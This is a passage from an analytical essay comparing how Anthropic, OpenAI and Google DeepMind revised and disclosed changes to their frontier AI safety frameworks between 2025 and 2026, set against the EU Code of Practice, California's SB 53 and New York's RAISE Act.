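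Whether any official will do so depends on powers and staff. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) said enforcement would start on 2 August 2026. Enforcement can include recalls, access to models and requests for information. For models already on the market, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) said it would start in 2027. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In a statement reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they worried that its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow AI development.

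The Code states that signing it doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. A missing changelog would be evidence that a signatory wasn't doing what it had promised, but the Commission would probably still have to show a breach of the Act.

### Thirty days in California

The governor signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" and review it at least once a year.

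If the company makes "a material modification" to its framework, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires it to "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish a changelog, a version number or the old wording, so a company that rewrote its whole framework might comply with a few paragraphs in a blog post. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

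The law doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, but the natural reading is that they begin on the day the company makes the change. On that reading, a new rule could be in force for a month before anyone outside the company sees it. Anthropic has made a stricter promise, to publish each new RSP by the day it takes effect.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements may matter more for changelogs than its duty to justify changes. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a company listed a dropped safeguard under the heading "Clarified", the state could argue that the entry was misleading. The company would presumably reply that anyone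 could read the new text.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees are well placed to notice when a model passes a threshold only because the threshold was reworded.

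### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the earlier text, uses California's sentence about material modifications almost word for word. Its requirements for the framework itself are slightly stricter, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

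| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Any update | Material modifications | Material modifications |
| What the developer must write | Changelog saying how and why, version number, date | Justification | Justification |
| Who receives it | AI Office, unredacted; the public gets summaries "as necessary" | The public, with some redactions allowed | The public, with some redactions allowed |
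| Deadline | Five business days after confirming the update | 30 days | 30 days |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Largest penalty for breaking the rule | The Code sets none | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reported that the amendment lowered New York's penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

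New York has also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both state laws could still face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) cites an executive order from President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome.

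### What counts as material

The developer first decides whether a change is material. If the Attorney General disagrees, a court would have to settle the question. The court might adapt the test from American securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It would then have to decide whose opinion replaces the investor's, since a safety researcher and a customer could judge the importance of the same edit very differently.

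New York may define "material modification" before California does. Davis Wright Tremaine described the New York department's rulemaking powers as broad, so its new office could perhaps define the term in a regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of its AI law's definitions every year, but only those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Material modification" isn't on the list because the law doesn't define it.

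Past revisions show how hard it would be to decide which changes are material. Anthropic called its May 2025 change to the insider footnote "a minor revision", but it seems material on any sensible test. OpenAI's narrowing of its rule on testing fine-tuned models may well be material too, and OpenAI had not listed that change.

Gradual changes are harder to catch. In March and again in May 2025, Anthropic loosened the security rule for a model that could replace its junior researchers. A company could describe each such change as modest and justify it separately, and neither state law requires it to explain the combined effect.

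A company that is unsure whether a change is material has reason to treat it as material, since writing a paragraph of explanation is easier than defending a lawsuit. However, a published justification draws attention to the change, and the state can examine it for anything misleading. A cautious legal department might therefore decide that it is safer to say less, in blander terms. It's hard to predict which of these pressures will be stronger.

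The Attorney General also has to find out that a change happened. Neither state law requires companies to keep old editions online or mark what changed. If a company doesn't announce a change, enforcement depends on the people who have been comparing PDFs since 2024, or on an employee willing to report it.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a chapter headed "Framework change management". The Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers and the company's executives can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to the board committee for safety and security and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the company's models in the EU. For each material update, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days with the changes and a justification.

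OpenAI's promise combines the Code's changelog with California's deadline. It gives the public more than either rule requires, since the Code doesn't guarantee that outsiders see the changelog and SB 53 doesn't require one. It is narrower than the Code because OpenAI promises entries only for "material" updates, a term it doesn't define. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, so the AI Office may receive a longer record. The PDF has no printed date or version number, which will make editions harder to tell apart.

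The larger problem is that the promise may not cover the Preparedness Framework, which people have been reading since 2023. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI is right about this, it has to publicly justify changes only to the new Frontier Governance Framework.

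The new document and the Preparedness Framework overlap heavily. For biological and chemical weapons, the new document's middle tier is the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, with the same 2021 baseline, and its top tier closely follows the Critical threshold. OpenAI could change the baseline in the Preparedness Framework alone, which would leave the old date in the new document. OpenAI would not have to explain the change unless it also affected how the company followed the document it had designated.

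OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its legal document covers influence operations and election interference because the EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The document sets no tiers for manipulation because, OpenAI explains, monitoring a model after release may deal with the risk better than testing it beforehand. This reason is clearer than the one OpenAI gave when it dropped the category, and it fits the view of the anonymous researcher who thought persuasion too hard to test before release.

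### Anthropic's separate documents

Anthropic made a similar split. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. The legal duty to justify changes therefore seems to apply to the compliance framework and not to the RSP. Anthropic's own rules still require it to keep a changelog for the RSP, but an inadequate entry might break only those rules and not the law.

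This reading isn't certain. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP very well. The legislature also noted that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, which in 2025 meant documents like the RSP and the Preparedness Framework. But the law requires each company to publish "a" framework, so one designated document seems to be enough.

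Even if SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't cover the RSP, its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to a changelog entry, an announcement post or a web note about a voluntary policy, because the ban doesn't depend on where a company makes the statement. The law may therefore be more useful against a misleading note than a missing one.

One argument for keeping two documents is that a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise only what it is sure to do. If the RSP were the legal document, Anthropic's lawyers would probably want to remove its more ambitious commitments. A separate compliance document lets the company keep them. But readers have to follow two texts, and Anthropic can revise the one with the stronger promises with less legal risk.

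METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, written in the voice of an imaginary developer, meant to help companies address the rules in one document. The August version had a chapter on updates, but its table of contents listed no changelog. The November version, revised after California passed SB 53, added a changelog section and a key showing which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with either.

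### Google DeepMind's third edition

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of the FSF on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the final Code and a week before SB 53 became law. It mentions neither, but parts of it closely follow the Code. Google DeepMind now promises to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework or its own compliance has been "materially undermined". Both phrases are in Measure 1.3 of the Code, which also requires a changelog, but version 3.0 doesn't have one.

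That doesn't prove a breach, because Google may have given the AI Office a separate document with a full changelog, which the Code would not oblige it to publish. People outside the AI Office had only the announcement post and the two editions to compare.

In the post, Flynn, King and Dragan announced a threshold for harmful manipulation, a broader approach to misalignment (the risk that a model's goals conflict with what people want) and a sharper process for assessing risk. The table compares their account with the framework's text.

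| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | In the post? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | One threshold, marked "exploratory" | Yes | Stricter |
| Large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | No approval needed | Approval of a safety case first | Yes | Stricter |
| Limited releases to outsiders | Could go ahead before approval | Approval first | The new rule, but not the old one | Stricter |
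| When to assess models | "Regularly" | Before a new model's first outside release, then after material improvements | In general terms | Stricter |
| First threshold for AI research | A model that could double the pace of AI progress | A model that "has been used" to speed up progress substantially | Only as sharper definitions | Looser |
| Cyberattack thresholds | Two | One | Only as sharper definitions | Probably looser |
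| Dependence on rivals | Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on others | Adoption protects society only if others do the same | No | Unclear |
| Updating the framework | Periodic review | An update at least once a year | No | Stricter |

The manipulation threshold is a real addition. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm becomes more likely. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2 for such a model, the lowest level it assigns to any threshold, arguing that this kind of harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways. It introduced the threshold five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion and ten weeks after the Code made manipulation a required subject. The post connects the threshold to Google's research on manipulation, which may well be the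 reason for it, but doesn't mention the Code as a reason.

The post could easily give readers the wrong impression about misalignment. The framework's misalignment section is "illustrative only" and has no recommended security level or criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the section's higher threshold, the only response is still "future work". The new protocols are instead in the section on AI research. When a model reaches a threshold in that section, staff have to consider misalignment as well as misuse in the safety case, and a governance body must approve the case before the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

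This rule was probably the best change in the edition, because a model that speeds up AI research could do a lot of harm without being released. But Google DeepMind doesn't define "large scale", and it changed the definition of the first AI research threshold in a way that works against the rule.

Version 2.0 covered a model that could double the pace of progress, while Version 3.0 covers one that has already been used to speed progress up. A model probably couldn't do that without large-scale internal use, which is supposed to come only after approval. Taken literally, a model would reach the threshold too late to trigger the review. Google DeepMind partly addresses this with alert thresholds, which warn staff that a model is getting close and can be based on evidence about the company's own pace of research. The second research threshold also still concerns what a model can do. Even so,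 a company that wanted the internal review to work would have kept the word "could", and the post doesn't mention its removal. The new definition also dropped the only number in the old one, so "sharper" is not an accurate description of it.

Google removed the condition on its own adoption of the protocols from the clause on competitors, and now makes the milder point that such measures do little for society unless the whole industry takes them. Under its criteria for accepting risk, Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and may count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to think that its own release adds little danger. OpenAI has to announce when it lowers its requirements because of a rival's release, but Google DeepMind has no such rule.

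Some of the omissions made Google DeepMind look worse than it deserved. Version 3.0 ended the exception that had let limited releases go ahead before approval. But the post describes reviews before external launches as existing practice, so only a reader who remembered the exception would know that the rule had become stricter.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework ends with a section headed "Past Updates and Changes". It gives the dates of versions 1.0 and 2.0 with a link to each, but doesn't describe any changes. Version 2.0 ended with a similar page that also listed corrections, which version 3.0 omits. The next edition, in April 2026, was the first to list what had changed.

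## February 2026: Anthropic's third version, explained outside its changelog

Anthropic rewrote its entire RSP in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, but the changelog entry is only 21 words long. In May 2025, it had used 115 words to explain a change to one footnote. In the version 3.0 entry, Anthropic calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post for "a summary of changes and the thinking behind them". The link is on the word "here", so a printed copy doesn't show where it leads.

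In the post, Anthropic offers "some of the thinking behind the changes" but doesn't list them. Its note on the updates page is only a little longer than the changelog entry and covers two additions, the new Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. To find out what Anthropic removed, a reader needs the policy's introduction and appendices, a copy of the old edition, and the public remarks of two Anthropic employees.

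### The reasons in the post

Anthropic built the first RSP on if-then commitments, which required the company to have matching safeguards if a model could do something dangerous. In the post, Anthropic assesses what that approach achieved. It had wanted a rule that would push its staff to build safeguards in time and an example that other companies would copy. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards were required.

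Anthropic says the first two hopes came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers, models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU also drew on the idea.

The other two did not. Thresholds turned out to be blurry, and Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. A company that can't say whether its model is dangerous is poorly placed to persuade its rivals to hold back. Meanwhile, governments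 had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness.

Anthropic's last reason is that the requirements of the higher levels are hard to meet. It cites a RAND report that describes the top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it restructured the RSP before its models reached those levels.

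These are the fullest reasons Anthropic has given for any revision, but the impossibility of SL5 doesn't show that the company's written standard was impossible to meet. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress, though Anthropic expected to need more than that minimum. GovAI equates ASL-4 security with RAND's SL4, one level below SL5.

The word "pause" does not appear in the post. Anthropic writes that it now aims for "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader could finish the post without learning that the company had promised to stop training in some circumstances and had withdrawn that promise.

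### The collective-action argument

Anthropic is more direct in the policy's introduction, where it argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind had called security a collective-action problem for similar reasons a year earlier.

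Anthropic writes that its previous RSP committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to" what other developers did, and that this has changed. That description makes the old policy sound stricter than it was, because since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

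Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe the change more accurately in their GovAI analysis. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

A table covering four thresholds sets out the new arrangement, with Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the other. For a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights to roughly SL4 and show that even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for such a model include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI searches for problems, and Risk Reports with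 outside review.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, which it sets out in an appendix. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must match them before going ahead.

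Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the concern raised in the introduction. They also don't help much if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. A third commitment, to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is similar, doesn't require any delay.

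### Versions 2.2 and 3.0 compared

The table sets the main rules in version 2.2 against those in version 3.0. Its last column covers Anthropic's official documents only.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Where Anthropic explained the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model without adequate safeguards | Interim measures, or else withdraw or delete the model; pause training of anything as capable | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Policy introduction; the post only in general terms |
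| Protecting weights from states | Required for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended to the industry | Post and introduction |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Several pages of criteria and expected controls | One paragraph of examples and a promise to keep protections as strong | An appendix, but only for future levels |
| A model that can replace a junior researcher | ASL-3 security and a written argument about misaligned goals | No threshold | Nowhere |
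| Radiological and nuclear weapons | In both weapons thresholds | Absent | Nowhere |
| Cyberattacks | Under continuing assessment | Absent | Nowhere |
| Baseline for help with weapons | The online resources of 2023 | None | Nowhere |
| When to assess models | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with an update for much stronger models | The post introduces the reports but not the end of the old schedule |
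| Telling the US government | Required when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | Absent | Nowhere |
| Reports that staff broke the policy | Publish information about them periodically | "May" publish | Nowhere |
| Recording changes | "Any differences", with the new text out before they take effect | "The differences", with the new text out by the effective date | Nowhere |

The change in the first row made headlines, and the introduction covers it reasonably well, except for the drills. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to run exercises for incidents that included pausing training at a threshold, and the third version also removes that requirement.

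Anthropic only partly explains the ASL-3 row. It writes in an appendix that specific lists of controls have proved "overly rigid" for future levels of ability, but that it still uses ASLs to describe the protections it already has. That would be a reason not to write a list for ASL-4, but Anthropic also removed the ASL-3 list, including the expectation that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security or closely related work, and the much-disputed insider footnote. GovAI stresses that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguard, and that may well be true. But anyone checking whether the protections are still "equally or more robust" now has to look up the standard in a superseded edition.

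The removal of the junior-researcher threshold had the most awkward timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite dropped it, Anthropic wrote on its updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

Convenience doesn't explain the change very well, though. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had used since May 2025, and a written argument about misaligned models. Anthropic had just published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 that contained much of that argument. The new edition also has a threshold for models in a position to sabotage their developer, which deals with a similar danger. So Anthropic had a decent case for the change but never presented it, even though the episode would have illustrated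 its "zone of ambiguity" as well as the biology example did.

Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic gave no reason for removing radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They guess that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI had given a reason when it moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its tracked list ten months earlier.

The guess fits cyberattacks less well. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to keep assessing them with the goal of setting a threshold in "a future iteration of this policy". The next iteration, version 3.0, didn't cover them. Anthropic could still do so in its separate compliance documents or in a Risk Report, where it has to explain how it chooses which threats to assess.

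Anthropic's third version removed the fourfold interval, so none of the three companies now has a testing schedule based on compute. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had dropped theirs in early 2025.

In the last row, "any differences" is harder to satisfy with a summary than "the differences". The stricter "any" was in force while Anthropic prepared the rewrite. The rewrite's changelog entry doesn't meet that standard, even if the linked post counts as part of the entry, because Anthropic left seven of the eleven changes in the table unexplained, and the post doesn't mention any of those seven. In April, when it published version 3.1, Anthropic wrote on the updates page that it would log "all" further changes both there and in the changelog.

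### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced hard requirements with a list of public goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It can change them, but says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it couldn't meet it.

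The goals vary in difficulty. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, which Anthropic counted as complete on 2 April, after choosing two projects and starting work. It then set more detailed goals for them. Another was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. This was a substantive technical goal, and Anthropic met it early by its own assessment.

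A Risk Report has to describe Anthropic's models, the threats, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they add significant risk, and always covers those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. On the updates page, Anthropic says the reports "quantify" risk, but the policy doesn't require a number.

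If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. The post doesn't mention this new power for the Trust, which Anthropic previously only had to consult or inform.

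Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it meets the same two-years-in-one test, so Anthropic's models didn't need a review in February, although the company was already piloting reviews. When a review is required, the reviewer gets a nearly complete copy of the report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and is free to publish criticism.

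### What Karnofsky and Kaplan added

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long account of it on the day of the release and said the views were his own. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, and started pushing for the new version the next month. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both kept the pause rule, therefore came out while he was already arguing against that rule.

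His account is more candid than the official one on several points. GovAI quotes him as saying that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He took significant responsibility for that change and accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky also gave a reason that isn't in the post or the policy. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the highest thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the weights against states by then without something like a pause, possibly lasting years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would have badly hurt the company, so he felt heavy pressure to conclude that models fell short or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure.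 This argument is much stronger than the one about SL5, but a company would find it uncomfortable to publish about its own risk assessments, which may be why it appeared only under his name.

His account may also help explain why Anthropic narrowed the insider footnote in May 2025. He wrote that staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, and that he thought this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Ryan Greenblatt had suspected something similar when the footnote changed. In the changelog entry for that edition, Anthropic argued only that such protection wasn't needed.

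Karnofsky and Anthropic's official documents give different reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem in the policy and emphasizes the political climate in the post. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the main purpose was to fix design flaws. He also doubted that the race between AI companies is a typical coordination problem, because some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. These explanations can all be true at once, but Anthropic does not say which one was decisive.

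Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. He denied that the change was a U-turn. The general public learned about it from the press, where TIME described it as Anthropic dropping the central pledge of its safety policy, a plainer description than any in the company's announcement.

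### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky's word "implied" is hard to reconcile with the earlier versions of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolded a critic for saying that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger quoted a bolded passage from version 1.0, where Anthropic wrote that its scheme implies "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety procedures fall behind. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote "we will pause training". These promises were explicit, though the escape clause made them conditional.

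Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, largely conceded this. He thought version 3.0 was an improvement, but said that he and many colleagues had shown poor judgment in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He also said that drafts close to the final text had been widely visible to staff for at least three months; outsiders got no notice.

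Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but still held that it had broken promises people relied on when they chose to work there or support it. Both points seem right to me from the record. Habryka similarly argued that the old policy was unworkable, but that a company should still answer for abandoning a promise.

Williams and Freund were more forgiving. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to think that dropping the pledge and saying so was the best of Anthropic's three options, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and paused, and so fallen behind. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk.

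They still worried about what Anthropic had given up. They thought a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger, and they didn't expect a Risk Report with the same conclusion to get a similar reaction. Chris Painter of METR made a related point to TIME, that without a tripwire the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

The two assessments differ most over the replacements. GovAI considers the Roadmap and the Risk Reports a real gain in transparency, especially about internal models, although Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Williams and Freund wanted firmer promises that would have added little burden, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level. They also thought a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

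Mowshowitz had less faith in public goals. He argued that the old commitments worked because people got angry when Anthropic broke them, and that missing a nonbinding target won't cause the same anger. In his second post on the new version, he said he was paying less attention than usual to the policy's exact wording because its basic principle was flexibility. He suggested that Anthropic replace the word "committed" with "intending".

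He slightly overstated the change when he wrote that Anthropic was now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others explicitly committed to hold back. The appendix on competitors requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly in front, whatever others have promised, though it could avoid that rule fairly easily by deciding that its lead wasn't significant.

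Mowshowitz also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Some evidence has come in since. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. At the end of November, Anthropic put off training its next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So Anthropic will sometimes hold back without the old pledge. Neither delay tests the harder case, in which Anthropic has a dangerous model and a rival is level with it.

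### An essay in place of a changelog

An essay can explain the reasons for changes better than a list can. Version 3.0 came from a single line of argument about unclear thresholds, slow governments and safeguards that one company can't put in place alone, and eleven separate entries would have broken it up. Together, the post and the introduction explain Anthropic's reasons better than any of its earlier changelogs did.

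They do badly on the rest. Neither gives the old wording. In the post's conclusion, Anthropic says the revision "amplifies what worked" and commits the company to more transparency, but it never says that some rules became looser. The essay form also made it easy to leave things out. In a changelog with a line for nuclear weapons, a missing reason would be visible, but readers of an essay about the theory behind a policy can easily miss that the subject is absent.

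A list of what the rewrite removed would have filled the gap in the changelog, which a redline would not have done, and compiling one wasn't a huge task. By mid-March, Williams and Freund had published a comparison under six headings that caught most of the important removals. Another reader built a website that shows every edition side by side, and announced it in *side by side comparison of rsp versions*. That reader got through all the editions in a little over an hour and thought the tone had moved from commitments towards something more like a reporting policy.

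Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for the Roadmap, whose goals were never binding. When it completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it moves the old text to an archive page, with the dates it set and removed the goal. Readers who want the exact wording of the pledge to pause have to find it themselves in version 2.2.

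## April to July 2026: four Anthropic updates and one from Google DeepMind

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times between April and July 2026. Each time it wrote a note on its updates page, added an entry to the changelog and linked a redline, which it had not done for version 3.0. Google DeepMind published one new edition of its framework in the same months, with its first list of changes.

Readers therefore had much more information than in February. They still had to compare the versions to learn how a threshold had changed, because Anthropic usually announced a revision without quoting the old or new wording.

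### Two accounts of version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 2 April. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that readers had found two places where the February text was unclear, and that neither of its "two minor updates" significantly changed the policy. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists three changes. Anthropic played down their importance there too, but acknowledged that the change to the AI research threshold "involves some substantive changes".

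A comparison with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) supports the changelog and turns up two further changes that Anthropic put in neither record.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | On the updates page? | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | AI doubles the pace of progress, or could replace Anthropic's whole research staff | Yes, as a clearer definition | Yes |
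| Pausing | Promises to delay that depend on competitors | The same, plus a statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Yes | Yes |
| Internal criticism of Risk Reports | "Separate internal reviewers" comment | Anthropic asks for internal feedback and may use it to improve the report | No | Yes, as a change in how it uses feedback |
| Unreleased models that a Risk Report covers | Those that add significant risk beyond the public models | Those that add significant risk beyond models in an earlier Risk Report | No | No |
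| Meaning of "highly capable" | Speeding up research in any of several fields, with hopes of measuring more than AI research | Crossing the AI research threshold | No | No |

The AI research threshold matters more than the others because it determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when Anthropic's promises to delay and its rule on outside review can apply.

On the updates page, Anthropic explained that "doubling the rate of progress" in this threshold could have meant either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done, and that it chose the first meaning. It didn't mention that a model now also crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Until February, the policy had a threshold for replacing one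 junior researcher. Anthropic dropped that threshold without explanation, then added the new replacement test five weeks later.

The new sentence about pausing doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, because any company is free to "strongly consider" pausing in cases its policy doesn't cover. Anthropic acknowledged on the page that this was already true under version 3.0. "Clarify" is an accurate word for this change, but not for the one in the next row of the table. The old text called for separate people to criticize a Risk Report before the chief executive saw it, and the new text doesn't specify who gives the feedback. Anthropic disclosed the new use for the feedback but not that the text no longer calls for separate reviewers.

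The change to which unreleased models a Risk Report covers could expand or reduce what Anthropic must report. Suppose Anthropic has already reported on a powerful internal model and then builds another that is just as risky. Version 3.0 required it to cover the new model, because the new model was riskier than anything on sale, but version 3.1 doesn't. If Anthropic instead releases a strong model between reports and then builds a similar internal one, version 3.1 requires it to cover the internal model and version 3.0 did not. Anthropic should have logged the change because it alters what the company must publish.

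### The Trust's new powers in version 3.2

Version 3.2, of 29 April, is the easiest of the four to follow because Anthropic used nearly the same sentence in both records. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief the Trust regularly.

Each of these changes gives the Trust more power. Anthropic previously had to consult the Trust about reviewers but could overrule it. The compulsory review applied only to highly capable models, and Anthropic had none, so the Trust could not require a review. Verbs in the notes such as "authorizes" show that the Trust gained power, but not what it could do before.

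Anthropic did not mention that, under the policy, a review requested by the Trust may be "public or private", so the Trust could commission one whose findings outsiders never see. Anthropic also gave no reason for the new powers. It could have presented them as a partial answer to critics, who had asked since 2024 why decisions about dangerous models rested with the chief executive and one employee.

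Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's next Risk Report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He wrote that the Trust had not used its new power by August, and he thought the Trust should at least request a review of the following report.

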